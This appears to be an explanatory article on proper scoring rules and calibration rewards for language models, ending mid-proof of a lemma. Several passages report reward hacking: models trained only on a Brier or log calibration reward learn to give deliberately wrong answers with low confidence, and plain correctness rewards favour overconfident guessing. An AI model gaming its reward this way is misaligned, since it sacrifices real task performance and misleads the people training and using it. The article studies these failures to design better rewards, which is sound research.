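# Rewarding honest confidence: the theorem on bounded proper scoring rules and why the log score fails

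## What is a proper scoring rule, and why score a model's confidence?

A proper scoring rule is a formula for grading probability forecasts. It compares the probability a forecaster stated with what happened and returns a penalty. Forecasters minimize their expected penalty by stating the probability they believe. Meteorologists developed the idea for rain forecasts, and economists adopted it to elicit beliefs. More recently, researchers have applied it to language models, which can learn to state how likely their answers are to be right. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) adds a scoring rule to the usual training reward for correct answers. It proves that if the rule's penalties stay within finite limits and correctness carries enough weight, a model gets the highest average reward by giving the answer most likely to be right and stating its true chance of being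 right. With the logarithmic score, whose penalties have no upper limit, stating the true chance is still best for any given answer, but a model can get a higher average reward from an answer that is probably wrong than from the one most likely to be right.

### A number next to the answer

Suppose someone asks a language model what year the astronomer Tycho Brahe died, and the model replies "1601" with a confidence of 0.7. The year is correct. The 0.7 is a separate claim about how likely the year is to be correct. For a user without an encyclopaedia to hand, it is the only guide to whether the answer needs checking. This stated confidence, written q, runs from 0 (certainly wrong) to 1 (certainly right).

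*Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) separates a model's stated confidence from two other signals of its uncertainty, the probabilities it assigns to the words it generates and behaviour such as hedging or refusing. These signals can conflict, so a model may be reliable on one and unreliable on another. Users rely mostly on what they can read, so the stated number is worth getting right.

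Without special training, a model's stated confidence tends to be far too high. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) reports an audit on MMLU-Pro, an exam with ten options per question, in which the main models got between 16% and 29% right while their average stated confidence was 60 to 78 percentage points above their accuracy. Those are weak models (blind guessing would get 10%), but overconfidence is not limited to exams that are too hard for the model. In *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) sampled ten responses per question from three small reasoning models on a set of training problems. Fewer than 5% of the responses stated a confidence below 0.5, and the stated values clustered at the same few high numbers whether the answer was right or wrong.

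### What the ordinary reward leaves out

The standard way to train a reasoning model is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, or RLVR. The model attempts a question, a program checks the answer against a reference, and the reward is 1 if they match and 0 if they don't. Training then makes high-reward behaviour more frequent.

Write p for the success probability, the true probability that the answer given is right. The expected reward is the average reward over the possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability:

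expected reward = p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0 = p

This reward does not depend on the confidence q. A model that answers "1601" earns the same reward whether its confidence is 0.99, 0.7 or 0.01, so the reward cannot train the model to give an informative confidence.

The reward also doesn't distinguish luck from knowledge. Suppose a model has narrowed Brahe's death down to ten equally plausible years and picks one. If it happens to pick 1601, it gets 1, the same as a model that had memorised the date. If it picks a wrong year or declines to answer, it gets 0. Guessing therefore gets 0.1 on average and declining gets nothing, so RLVR favours guessing. Damani and colleagues say that this encourages overconfident guessing. The formula supports only the claim about guessing, because the reward doesn't depend on the confidence stated with the answer. In their own RLVR baseline, the training format had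 no place for a confidence, and the researchers asked for one only during evaluation.

### What p means once the answer exists

An obvious objection to speaking of "the true probability that the answer is right" is that this probability would seem to be either 1 or 0. Brahe died in 1601, so once the model has written a year for his death, that year is either right or wrong.

Damani and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that the outcome is settled as soon as the answer exists, but a predictor with limited information or computing power can still be uncertain about it. So p is the probability of success given what the model knows and can compute. This is a degree of belief, which Heckerman (2023), in *Heckerthoughts*, contrasts with a long-run fraction in repeated trials. A degree of belief always depends on background information and makes sense for a single event, but both kinds of probability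 follow the same arithmetic.

For a model in training, the two readings nearly coincide. Training averages the reward over many questions. Across cases the model cannot tell apart, the average depends only on the fraction of its answers that are right, so that fraction is the relevant p. The value of p therefore depends on both the answer and the information available to the model. The answer "1601" might have p = 0.7 for a model working from memory and p = 0.99 for one that has just read a biography, and neither figure is a mistake. In mathematics, where the question determines the correct answer, more computation alone can push p towards 0 or 1.

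For the same reason, it matters when the model states its confidence. Finlay, Kurien and colleagues (2026), in *CALIBER*, distinguish the chance of success given only the question from the chance given the question, the written reasoning and the final answer. For a long multiplication, the first is the share of attempts that would come out right. The second can be much higher or lower depending on the written working, which might include a carried digit that looks doubtful. In the training scheme of Damani and colleagues, the model states its confidence after it reasons and answers, so p is the chance that this particular answer is right given everything written so far.

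### Paying for an honest number

Weather services had the same problem long before language models existed. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, complained that a badly chosen scoring system led to forecasters "playing the system", because working out which forecast would score well was often easier than predicting the weather. He wanted a score they could not game this way, at least for forecasts given as probabilities.

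A scoring rule S(q, a) is a penalty for stating confidence q when the outcome is a, where a is 1 if the answer was right and 0 if it was wrong. Lower is better. Since the outcome is uncertain when the model commits to q, what counts is the expected penalty:

expected penalty = p × S(q, 1) + (1 − p) × S(q, 0)

The rule is proper if, for every p, setting q = p minimizes the expected penalty. It is strictly proper if every other q gives a larger expected penalty.

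Many reasonable-looking penalties fail to reward honest confidence. The simplest is the gap between confidence and outcome, which gives a report of 0.7 a penalty of 0.3 if the answer is right and 0.7 if it is wrong. When the probability p of a right answer is 0.7, the honest report has an expected penalty of 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.42. Claiming certainty brings no penalty when the answer is right and a penalty of 1 when it is wrong, so its expected penalty is only 0.30, and the model does better by exaggerating. Gneiting and Raftery (2005) make the same point in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* about what they call the linear score, which is intuitively appealing but improper. Squaring the gap reverses the order, because the honest report's expected penalty falls to 0.21 while that of claiming certainty stays at 0.30.

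A rule can also be proper but nearly useless. The zero-one score, which Gneiting and Raftery list, gives a penalty of 1 when the side the forecast favours turns out wrong and 0 otherwise. With p = 0.7, the honest report has the lowest possible expected penalty, 0.3, but so do reports of 0.51 and 0.99. A model trained on this score would learn only which side of one half to report. Under a strictly proper rule, only reporting p itself minimises the expected penalty.

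According to Waghmare and Ziegel's *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (2025), Brier was the first to look for a score that a dishonest forecaster could not game, and John McCarthy first stated the general condition clearly in 1956. I. J. Good had proposed the logarithmic score in 1952, and the spherical score came out of psychology in 1964. Leonard Savage's 1971 paper made proper scoring rules part of the foundations of subjective probability. The modern reference is Gneiting and Raftery's article, published in a journal in 2007, which gave the theory a general mathematical footing.

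### The Brier, log and spherical scores

Three strictly proper rules come up most often. For a right-or-wrong outcome, and written as penalties, they are:

Brier score: S(q, a) = (q − a)²

Log score: S(q, a) = −a ln q − (1 − a) ln(1 − q)

Spherical score: S(q, a) = −[qa + (1 − q)(1 − a)] / √(q² + (1 − q)²)

One of the log score's two terms is always zero, so the score is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to what happened. The spherical score divides that same probability by the length of the vector (q, 1 − q), and this division makes the rule proper.

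| Confidence q | Answer | Brier | Log | Spherical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | right | 0.9801 | 4.605 | −0.010 |
| 0.01 | wrong | 0.0001 | 0.010 | −1.000 |
| 0.5 | right | 0.25 | 0.693 | −0.707 |
| 0.5 | wrong | 0.25 | 0.693 | −0.707 |
| 0.99 | right | 0.0001 | 0.010 | −1.000 |
| 0.99 | wrong | 0.9801 | 4.605 | −0.010 |
| Range over all q | either | 0 to 1 | 0 to infinity | −1 to 0 |

The negative numbers in the last column don't matter, because adding 1 to every spherical penalty would make the penalties range from 0 to 1 without changing which q is best.

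A rule is bounded if all its penalties lie between two fixed finite numbers. The Brier and spherical scores are bounded. The log score isn't, and its penalties can rise far above the entries of 4.605. If the model states a confidence of 0.001 and the answer is right, the penalty is 6.9. At 0.0001 it is 9.2, and every further division by ten adds another 2.3. If the model states exactly 0 and the answer is right, the penalty is infinite.

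Some of the literature uses a weaker condition that is easy to confuse with boundedness. Boutilier (2011), in *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts*, considers only "regular" rules, whose payments are finite whenever the forecaster gave the actual outcome a probability above zero. The log score meets this condition but is still unbounded, because its penalty is finite at every q above zero but grows without limit as q approaches zero.

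The original papers differ from this report in two conventions. Gneiting and Raftery treat scores as rewards to maximise, so their formulas have the opposite sign. Waghmare and Ziegel note that most newer work minimises scores, and concede that they should then be called loss functions. Brier summed the squared gap over both outcomes, rain and no rain, which doubles every value and gives a range of 0 to 2.

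### Calibrated and uninformative

A scoring rule grades one answer at a time, while calibration is a property of many answers together. A model is calibrated if about 70% of the answers it gives with confidence 0.7 are right, and likewise at every other confidence level. Brier checked 85 rain forecasts this way, grouping them by stated probability. Rain fell on no more than half the occasions in any group, even the one where forecasters had given a probability of 80% or more.

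The usual summary today is the expected calibration error, or ECE. One sorts the answers into M bins by stated confidence (Damani and colleagues use ten), takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its share of the answers:

ECE = Σ (|Bₘ| / N) × |acc(Bₘ) − conf(Bₘ)|

Here N is the number of answers, |Bₘ| is the number in bin m, and acc and conf are the accuracy and mean confidence within that bin. A perfect total is zero. If a fifth of all answers fall in a bin with mean confidence 0.95 and accuracy 0.70, that bin adds 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.05 to the total.

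A model can also easily reach an ECE of 0 without knowing anything about individual answers. Suppose two models each answer 100 questions and get 60 right. The first states 0.6 every time. All its answers land in one bin, where confidence and accuracy are both 0.6, so its ECE is 0. The second states 0.9 on fifty questions and gets 45 of them right, and states 0.3 on the other fifty and gets 15 right. Its ECE is also 0, but only the second model's confidence helps a user decide which answers to check.

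The Brier score does separate the two models, averaging 0.24 for the first and 0.15 for the second. AUROC also separates them. It is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. The first model's AUROC is 0.50, which is chance level, and the second's is 0.81. Brier gave a similar example of ten forecasts in which it rained three times. Forecasting a 0.3 chance of rain every time would have scored 0.42 on his scale, which doubles the scores used here, while the actual forecasts scored 0.19.

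Correcting one of the two faults can leave the other unchanged, as results for the RLVR model of Damani and colleagues show. On a set of questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs, some of which were deliberately removed, the model got 63.0% right, with an ECE of 0.37, a Brier score of 0.37 and an AUROC of 0.50. A model that always claimed complete certainty would get the same figures, because its ECE would be 1 − 0.63, its Brier score would equal the share of wrong answers, and its confidence would be the same for right and wrong answers. Replacing each claim of certainty with 63% would reduce the ECE to zero but leave the AUROC at 0.50.

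## Why is the true probability the best confidence to report?

A model that claims certainty about every answer loses nothing under RLVR, because the confidence does not enter the reward. Damani and colleagues bring it in by subtracting the Brier score. With a = 1 for a right answer and a = 0 for a wrong one, their reward is

R = a − (q − a)²

They call training on this reward RLCR (reinforcement learning with calibration rewards). A right answer given with confidence q earns 1 − (1 − q)², and a wrong one earns −q². If the model answers "1601" with confidence 0.9, it gets 0.99 if the year is right and −0.81 if wrong. With confidence 0.5, it gets 0.75 or −0.25.

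### Theorem 1

It isn't obvious that a reward with two terms produces what either term would produce alone. Damani and colleagues raise the worry themselves: a model might learn to give answers that are certain to be wrong, because a wrong answer with a confidence of 0 has no Brier penalty. Their Theorem 1 rules this out. Suppose each answer y that the model could give has a success probability p(y), so that a is 1 with probability p(y) and 0 otherwise. Then the reward has two properties:

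- Calibration incentive: for any answer y, expected reward is highest when q = p(y).
- Correctness incentive: among all answers whose confidence is honest, meaning q = p(y), expected reward is highest for the answer with the largest p(y).

Together, the calibration and correctness incentives ensure that giving the answer most likely to be right, with its true probability as the confidence, maximizes the expected reward. For any answer, the calibration incentive means that changing the reported confidence to the true probability cannot lower the expected reward. The correctness incentive means that then switching to the most likely answer, and reporting that answer's true probability, cannot lower it either.

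The correctness incentive depends on how large the scoring rule's penalties can get and requires a separate proof. The calibration incentive can be proved in a few lines of algebra.

### The Brier score

Fix an answer with success probability p. The penalty is (1 − q)² if the answer is right and q² if it is wrong, so the expected penalty is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q²

Multiplying out gives p − 2pq + pq² + q² − pq². The two pq² terms cancel and leave q² − 2pq + p. Adding and subtracting p² turns this into

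expected penalty = p(1 − p) + (q − p)²

The confidence q appears only in the squared term, which is zero when q = p and positive otherwise. So reporting the true probability p gives a lower expected penalty than reporting any other confidence.

*Theory and Applications of Proper Scoring Rules* (Dawid and Musio, 2014) calls p(1 − p) the entropy and (q − p)² the discrepancy. The entropy is the penalty that remains even when q = p. It is largest when the answer is equally likely to be right or wrong, and zero when it is certain to be one or the other. The discrepancy is the extra penalty for reporting something other than p.

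Suppose p = 0.7. If the model reports 0.7, its expected penalty is just the entropy, 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. Reporting 0.9 adds 0.04, for a total of 0.25, and reporting 1 adds 0.09, for a total of 0.30. The average reward for correctness is 0.7, so after subtracting the penalty, the expected reward is 0.49 for reporting 0.7, 0.45 for 0.9 and 0.40 for 1. Under RLVR, the expected reward would be 0.7 in all three cases.

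The effect of a small increase in q also shows why the optimum is at p. If the answer is right, the penalty falls at a rate of 2(1 − q). If it is wrong, the penalty rises at a rate of 2q. Weighted by their probabilities, the two effects are p × 2(1 − q) and (1 − p) × 2q. At q = 0.9 and p = 0.7, the gain is 0.14 and the loss is 0.54, so the model should lower its confidence. At q = 0.7, both are 0.42 and cancel out. With the unsquared gap, both rates are 1 at every q, so exaggerating confidence lowers the expected penalty whenever p is above one half.

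### The log and spherical scores

The expected log penalty is

−p ln q − (1 − p) ln(1 − q)

For the same answer with p = 0.7, the expected penalty is 0.611 for the honest report of 0.7 and 0.765 for a report of 0.9. A report of 1 has an infinite expected penalty, because the answer is wrong 30% of the time and the penalty is then infinite.

| Confidence q, when p = 0.7 | Brier | Log | Spherical |
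|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.693 | −0.707 |
| 0.7 | 0.21 | 0.611 | −0.762 |
| 0.9 | 0.25 | 0.765 | −0.729 |
| 1 | 0.30 | infinite | −0.700 |

Every column has its lowest value at 0.7. For the log score, Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues (2025), in *Rewarding Doubt*, prove this with calculus. In terms of penalties, the slope of the expected penalty with respect to q is

(q − p) / (q(1 − q))

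The denominator is positive for every q strictly between 0 and 1, so the slope is negative when q is below p and positive when q is above p. The expected penalty is therefore lowest when q equals p.

The log score also splits into an entropy and a discrepancy, which Dawid and Musio identify as the Shannon entropy and the Kullback-Leibler discrepancy. The Kullback-Leibler discrepancy is never negative and is zero only when the reported and true distributions agree, which gives another proof of the same result. Unlike the Brier discrepancy, it isn't symmetric. If the true probability is 0.7, reports of 0.5 and 0.9 each add 0.04 to the expected Brier penalty, but under the log score 0.5 adds 0.082 and 0.9 adds 0.154.

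The expected penalty under the spherical score is minus the length of the vector (p, 1 − p) times the cosine of the angle between that vector and (q, 1 − q). The length doesn't depend on q, so the expected penalty is lowest when the cosine is greatest, which happens when the two vectors point the same way. Since the entries of each vector add up to 1, that happens only when q = p.

### The general proof

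None of these results depends on how large the correctness reward is. Damani and colleagues prove the general statement, their Lemma 1, for any reward of the form

R = λa − S(q, a)

where λ is the amount paid for a right answer and S is a scoring rule. The RLCR reward is the case where λ = 1 and S is the Brier score. For an answer with success probability p, the expected reward is

λp − [p × S(q, 1) + (1 − p) × S(q, 0)]

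The first term is the same whatever confidence the model reports. To make the expected reward as high as possible by choosing q, the model therefore has to make the expression in square brackets as low as possible. That expression is the expected penalty, and a rule is proper precisely when q = p minimises the expected penalty for every p. So q = p maximises the expected reward if S is proper, and if S is not proper there is some p for which it doesn't. (One line of the printed proof lacks the brackets, which flips the sign of its last term. The argument is unaffected.)

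The lemma is a special case of the fact that equivalent scoring rules have the same best report. Waghmare and Ziegel treat two scoring rules as equivalent if multiplying the first by a positive constant and adding a function of the outcome alone gives the second. The correctness reward λa depends only on the outcome, so adding it does not change the best report.

This proof does not require the penalties to be bounded. The log score is also proper, so for any answer with p strictly between 0 and 1, a model does best by reporting p. In their main text, Damani and colleagues warn that the Brier term cannot be replaced with just any proper scoring rule, and they give the log score as an example. That warning concerns only the correctness incentive. In an appendix comparing the Brier and log scores, they state that both give the model an incentive to report its true chance of being right.

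The proof also works if λ is negative. If the reward deducted ten points for every right answer, reporting the honest confidence would still be optimal, but the model would earn more by answering wrongly. The calibration incentive alone doesn't constrain which answer the model gives.

### Training with the log score

Bani-Harouni and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B Instruct in a setting where the only incentive was calibration. The model first answered a trivia question from the TriviaQA dataset. They then treated the answer as fixed and trained only the confidence, using the negative of the log penalty as the reward. They did not need a correctness reward, because the model could not change its answer to earn a better score.

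An unbounded score can evidently train a model to report honest confidence. Expected calibration error fell from 0.346 to 0.023, and AUROC rose from 0.59 to 0.86. Accuracy stayed at 63.1%, as expected when the training doesn't change the answers.

Results were worse in other settings. With a smaller model, Qwen 2.5 3B, calibration error on the same dataset fell from 0.533 to 0.148, still far from the optimum. When the researchers gave the TriviaQA-trained Llama model commonsense questions, its calibration error was 0.293, slightly worse than the untrained model's 0.282, although AUROC improved from 0.54 to 0.64. Lemma 1 identifies the confidence with the highest expected reward, but it doesn't guarantee that training will find it, especially on questions unlike those in the training set.

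### Why the rule should be strictly proper

Under a rule that is merely proper, the true probability is one of the best reports, but there may be others. In the extreme case, the penalty is constant, say S(q, a) = 0.3 for every confidence and every outcome. This rule is bounded, and it is proper because no report has a lower expected penalty than the true probability p. But reporting 0.01 or 0.99 also gives an expected penalty of 0.3.

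If the scoring rule S is always zero, the reward λa − S becomes the ordinary RLVR reward. RLVR therefore technically satisfies Lemma 1, because every report is a best report, including the true probability. Damani and colleagues define "proper" in the weak sense, and their abstract states the guarantee for any bounded, proper scoring rule, which would literally include a constant one. Their formal general statement, Corollary 1, assumes a strictly proper rule, and this is the version to rely on.

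A graph of the expected penalty against the success probability p shows the difference between the two kinds of rule. For a fixed confidence q, the expected penalty is a straight line from S(q, 0) at p = 0 to S(q, 1) at p = 1. Under the Brier score, the line for q = 0.9 falls from 0.81 to 0.01, passing through 0.25 at p = 0.7. The expected penalty for honest reports is p(1 − p), an arch that never rises above any of these lines. The line for q = 0.9 touches the arch only at p = 0.9. At every other p, a model that reports 0.9 has a higher expected penalty than an honest one, and the difference is the vertical distance between the line and the arch.

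For a strictly proper rule, each line touches the curve of honest penalties at only one point, so the curve has no straight stretches. Gneiting and Raftery prove a general version of this, with the signs reversed. Under the constant penalty, the curve is a flat line, and the line for every q lies on top of it. Under the zero-one score, the curve is a tent with two straight sides, and all confidences above one half have the same line, which runs along one side.

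Under a strictly proper scoring rule, any misreport raises the expected penalty, as *Strictly proper scoring rules for node selection tasks on graphs* (2026) notes, but the increase can be tiny. Under the Brier score, reporting 0.8 when the true probability is 0.7 adds only 0.01 to the expected penalty. On a single answer, the penalty for reporting 0.8 is 0.05 lower than for reporting 0.7 if the answer is right and 0.15 higher if it is wrong, so a training run needs many answers before the average difference can be distinguished from noise.

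The log score gives a stronger incentive for honest reporting than the Brier score when the true probability is near 0 or 1. If an answer is 99% likely to be right and the model reports 99.9%, the expected Brier penalty rises by about 0.00008 and the expected log penalty by about 0.014, which is more than 170 times as much. If the answer is 70% likely to be right and the model reports 90%, the log increase is only about four times as large as the Brier increase. If honest confidence were all that mattered, this would favour the log score, at least for applications where the difference between 99% and 99.9% is important.

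Some of that advantage disappears in practice because a computer cannot train on an infinite penalty. Bani-Harouni and colleagues therefore treat any confidence below 0.001 as 0.001 and any above 0.999 as 0.999. They acknowledge that the model then cannot distinguish between confidences within each of those ranges, but argue that the effect is minor. The scoring rule does lose strictness, since a model whose answer has a one in ten thousand chance of being right gains nothing by reporting 0.0001 instead of 0.001. In their experiments, this did not merge any of the available reports, because the model chose a whole number from 0 to 10, which the researchers divided by ten, so each range contained only one possible report.

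### More than calibration on average

Over many questions, the average penalty is lowest when the penalty in each case is as low as possible. This requires more than calibration. Let X be everything available to the model when it states its confidence, namely the question, its reasoning and its answer. A theorem by Waghmare and Ziegel implies that, under a strictly proper rule, the average penalty is at its minimum only if the stated confidence equals the probability of being right given X, for practically every X that can occur.

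Calibration is a much weaker requirement than reporting the true probability for each question. Gneiting and Raftery observe that a forecast based only on the historical record, such as the usual range of July temperatures in Seattle, is calibrated by construction but often not very sharp, meaning it spreads its probability widely. The earlier model that states 0.6 for all 100 questions is calibrated in the same way. But if something in its reasoning separates fifty questions on which it is 90% accurate from fifty on which it is 30% accurate, 0.6 is the wrong report for all 100.

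The cost of ignoring the difference can be worked out with a decomposition that Waghmare and Ziegel describe:

average penalty = miscalibration − discrimination + uncertainty

For the Brier score, miscalibration is the average squared gap between each stated confidence and the accuracy of the answers that share it. Discrimination is the average squared gap between those accuracies and the overall accuracy. Uncertainty is the overall accuracy times the overall error rate. In the example, uncertainty is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24 and miscalibration is zero for both ways of reporting. Discrimination is zero when always stating 0.6 and 0.3² = 0.09 when stating 0.9 and 0.3, which is the whole difference between the two Brier scores, 0.24 and 0.15.

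A perfectly calibrated model can still lower its penalty by separating questions it is more likely to get right from those it is less likely to get right. Suppose the fifty questions at 0.9 consist of twenty-five that the model always gets right and twenty-five that it gets right 80% of the time. Reporting 0.9 for all fifty is perfectly calibrated, but if the model can tell the two groups apart, reporting 1 and 0.8 instead lowers the average penalty from 0.09 to 0.08. The model can keep lowering its penalty this way until it has used every distinction it can draw.

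An always-certain model with 63% accuracy, like the RLVR model described earlier, has a Brier score of 0.37. This score is the sum of a miscalibration term of 0.37², or about 0.137, and an uncertainty term of 0.63 × 0.37, or about 0.233. To score below 0.233, the model would have to recognise which of its answers are more likely to be right.

A model that cannot do this can do no better than report 63%. The best report depends on the information in X and does not require a deeper true probability behind the outcomes. *Beyond Strictly Proper Scoring Rules* (2020) similarly points out that whether a rule is strictly proper depends only on its formula, so one can check this without believing that any true distribution exists. The reward depends on how often answers are right, so a model that believes its answers are 90% likely to be right, when 70% of them are, still earns more on average by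 reporting 0.7.

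## Why does the reward still favour the answer most likely to be right?

Lemma 1 identifies the best confidence to state for a fixed answer. In training, though, the model also chooses the answer, and with it p, the probability that the answer is right. Asked when Tycho Brahe died, a model could reply "last Tuesday" and state a confidence of 0. Because the answer is certainly wrong, that confidence is exactly right and the Brier penalty is zero. A sincere "1601" with p = 0.7 and a stated confidence of 0.7 has an expected penalty of 0.21, so the scoring rule alone favours the wrong answer.

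A model that says Brahe died last Tuesday and reports a confidence of 0 is still calibrated, because the probability that its answer is right is 0. The incentive to answer correctly is at risk, however, because it holds only if the reward for a right answer always outweighs the penalty that a model could avoid by answering wrongly on purpose.

### Forecasters who can influence the outcome

The theory of scoring rules was developed for forecasters who could not influence the events they predicted. A meteorologist who announces a 30% chance of rain cannot affect whether it rains. McCarthy assumed in 1956 that neither the forecaster nor the person paying for the forecast "can influence the predicted event". *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) quotes this assumption and works out what happens without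 it.

Suppose traffic is hard to predict on Route A and easy to predict on Route B. A forecaster rewarded by a proper scoring rule can announce a terrible jam on Route A. Drivers then take Route B, where the forecaster earns a good score for an accurate prediction, and nobody learns whether Route A would have jammed.

Boeken and colleagues also give a numerical example. A decision-maker has two options, with 50% and 25% chances of success, and takes whichever the forecaster rates higher. If the forecaster is honest about both, the decision-maker takes the first option and the forecaster's expected Brier penalty is 0.25. If the forecaster claims that the first option has only a 20% chance, the decision-maker takes the second, and the expected penalty falls to about 0.19. The lie can't be detected from the outcomes, because the forecast for the chosen option is accurate.

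A language model doesn't have to mislead anyone, because it chooses the answer itself. If it is considering two dates for Brahe's death, one with a 50% chance of being right and one with a 25% chance, the Brier score alone favours giving the second date with an honest confidence of 0.25.

In other settings, the stated probability changes what happens. In *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) imagine a newspaper whose AI predicts whether a bank will suffer a run. Readers see the prediction before deciding whether to withdraw their money. If they respond as the researchers assume, exactly three forecasts would be accurate once published: 10%, 60% and 90%. Their expected Brier penalties are 0.09, 0.24 and 0.09. A forecaster choosing among these three would be indifferent between making a run unlikely and making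 it very likely, and would prefer either to leaving the outcome uncertain.

The best-scoring forecast need not be accurate. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that for every strictly proper rule, there are situations in which only one forecast would be accurate but a different one scores higher. They also show that if the public's response is drawn at random from a suitably smooth family, almost surely no forecast strictly between 0 and 1 is both accurate and optimal.

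*Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022) gets a similar result from a simpler model. A forecast q moves the probability of the event from p to αq + (1 − α)p, where α measures the forecaster's influence. Under any strictly proper rule, a small change to an honest forecast then raises the expected score, unless p is 0, one half or 1. With the Brier score, α = 0.25 and p = 0.7, Chan's formula gives a best forecast of 0.8 if there is no separate penalty for misreporting. That forecast raises the event's true probability only to 0.725. The forecaster exaggerates upwards when p is above one half and downwards when it is below. In a second model, extreme forecasts make the event less predictable, as when a candidate's supporters stay at home because victory looks certain, so the forecaster gives a less extreme forecast than the honest one.

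RLCR avoids part of this problem because the model states its confidence after its answer, so the confidence can't affect whether the answer is right. Once the model has answered "1601" for the year Brahe died, stating a confidence of 0.9 instead of 0.7 doesn't change whether that is correct. Honest confidence therefore remains optimal for every answer. But the scoring rule still favours predictable outcomes, and a model can score well on it by choosing a predictably wrong answer.

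### Why a proper rule alone favours extremes

The reward favours predictable outcomes because of the shape of the best expected score, which an honest report earns. Under the Brier score, that expected score is −p(1 − p), a valley that falls from 0 at p = 0 to −0.25 at p = 0.5 and rises back to 0 at p = 1.

Every proper rule produces a curve that bends this way or is straight. Chen and Waggoner (2017), in *Informational Substitutes*, give a short proof of this classic result using the straight lines described earlier. For scores instead of penalties, the best expected score at each p is the height of the highest line there. A curve that follows the highest of a set of straight lines is convex, meaning that the straight segment between any two of its points never passes below the curve.

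A convex curve on the interval from 0 to 1 reaches its highest value at one or both ends, because its height at any p in between is at most a weighted average of its heights at the ends. So if a model could choose p freely and the scoring rule were its only reward, one of the two extremes would be at least as good as any p in between, and better if the rule were strictly proper. Under the Brier, log and spherical scores, certain failure is as good as certain success.

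Convexity also makes a scoring rule useful in ordinary forecasting. It let the calibrated model in the earlier example lower its average penalty by separating the answers it always got right from the others. A forecaster normally has to know more to move its forecasts towards 0 or 1, but one that controls the event can do so without knowing more.

A model trained on the Brier score alone gets the same reward for being certain that a right answer is right as for being certain that a wrong answer is wrong, but the second is easier to achieve. The model can write nonsense in response to practically every question and be certain that it is wrong, whereas it has to be able to solve the problem to be certain of a right answer.

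A model rewarded only for how well its confidence matches its correctness can learn to answer wrongly or decline to answer, with low confidence, because this earns more reward than an honest attempt. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) call this confidence reward hacking in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*. They trained Qwen 2.5 3B Instruct, a small language model, to produce both an answer and a confidence, with the negative Brier score as the whole reward. Its accuracy was 0.03% on the easy questions of BigMath, a collection of mathematics problems, and 0.00% on HotpotQA, which tests reasoning over several texts. The same model trained on correctness alone reached 95.4% and 65.7% respectively. Training on the log score alone also left accuracy close to zero on every dataset.

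Damani and colleagues warn that earlier methods that trained models for calibration alone, including the log-score training of Bani-Harouni and colleagues, carry the same danger. The warning applies to the log-score reward only if the model can also learn to change its answers, which it could not do in Bani-Harouni and colleagues' experiments.

### What the correctness reward changes

The remedy is to reward correct answers as well as honest confidence. Tan and colleagues point to a version of this idea in a 1966 article by Shuford, Albert and Massengill, in which a respondent offers several possible answers with a confidence for each and earns a constant bonus if the right answer is among them. *Teaching LLMs to Abstain via Fine-Grained Semantic Confidence Reward* (2025) adds a reward of 1 for a correct answer, so that the model cannot maximise its confidence reward by giving the same wrong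 answer every time.

To see whether such a payment is large enough, one has to compare answers at their best. Let W(p) be the best attainable reward, the expected reward for an answer with success probability p when the model states its confidence honestly:

W(p) = λp − [p × S(p, 1) + (1 − p) × S(p, 0)]

W is the expected reward from Lemma 1 with q = p. The correctness incentive requires that W never fall as p increases.

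With the Brier score, the expression in brackets is p(1 − p). Without a correctness reward, λ = 0 and W(p) = −p(1 − p). If λ = 1, as in RLCR, W(p) = p − p(1 − p) = p².

| Success probability p | Correctness reward alone: p | Brier score alone: −p(1 − p) | Both together: p² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | −0.09 | 0.01 |
| 0.3 | 0.3 | −0.21 | 0.09 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.7 | 0.7 | −0.21 | 0.49 |
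| 0.9 | 0.9 | −0.09 | 0.81 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Replacing "1601" with "last Tuesday" raises the expected reward from −0.21 to 0 under the Brier score alone, but lowers it from 0.49 to 0 under the combined reward. The expected Brier score is also higher for an answer with a 25% chance of being right than for one with a 50% chance. The expected combined reward is 0.25 for the 50% answer and 0.0625 for the 25% answer.

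Under the RLCR reward, the best attainable rewards for two answers with success probabilities p and r differ by p² − r² = (p − r)(p + r). This difference is positive whenever p is larger than r, which proves that the reward favours the answer more likely to be right.

The table also shows that W is almost flat when the model has little chance of being right. Raising that chance from 0% to 10% adds 0.1 to the expected reward under RLVR but only 0.01 under RLCR. RLCR still ranks the answers correctly, but it gives the model little incentive to look for a better one on very hard questions.

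### Proof of Lemma 2

For rules other than the Brier score, Damani and colleagues prove a general result, their Lemma 2. For a proper scoring rule S and a correctness reward λ, the more probable answer always has at least as high a best attainable reward if and only if

S(p, 1) − S(p, 0) ≤ λ for every p from 0 to 1

The left side is the penalty for a right answer minus the penalty for a wrong one, both at stated confidence p. At low confidence this difference is usually positive, because a confidence of 0.1 is further from the outcome when the answer is right (outcome 1) than when it is wrong (outcome 0).

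The proof computes the slope of W and asks when it can be negative. Assume that the penalties change smoothly with the confidence, and write S′(q, 1) and S′(q, 0) for their rates of change as q increases. Differentiating W with the product rule gives

W′(p) = λ − S(p, 1) + S(p, 0) − [p × S′(p, 1) + (1 − p) × S′(p, 0)]

The terms outside the brackets give the effect of the higher chance of being right. The terms inside give the effect of stating a higher confidence, as an honest model must when p rises.

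The next step is to show that the expression in brackets is zero, using a standard representation of proper rules. For every smooth proper rule there is a weight function ω(q), never negative, such that

S′(q, 1) = −(1 − q) × ω(q)

S′(q, 0) = q × ω(q)

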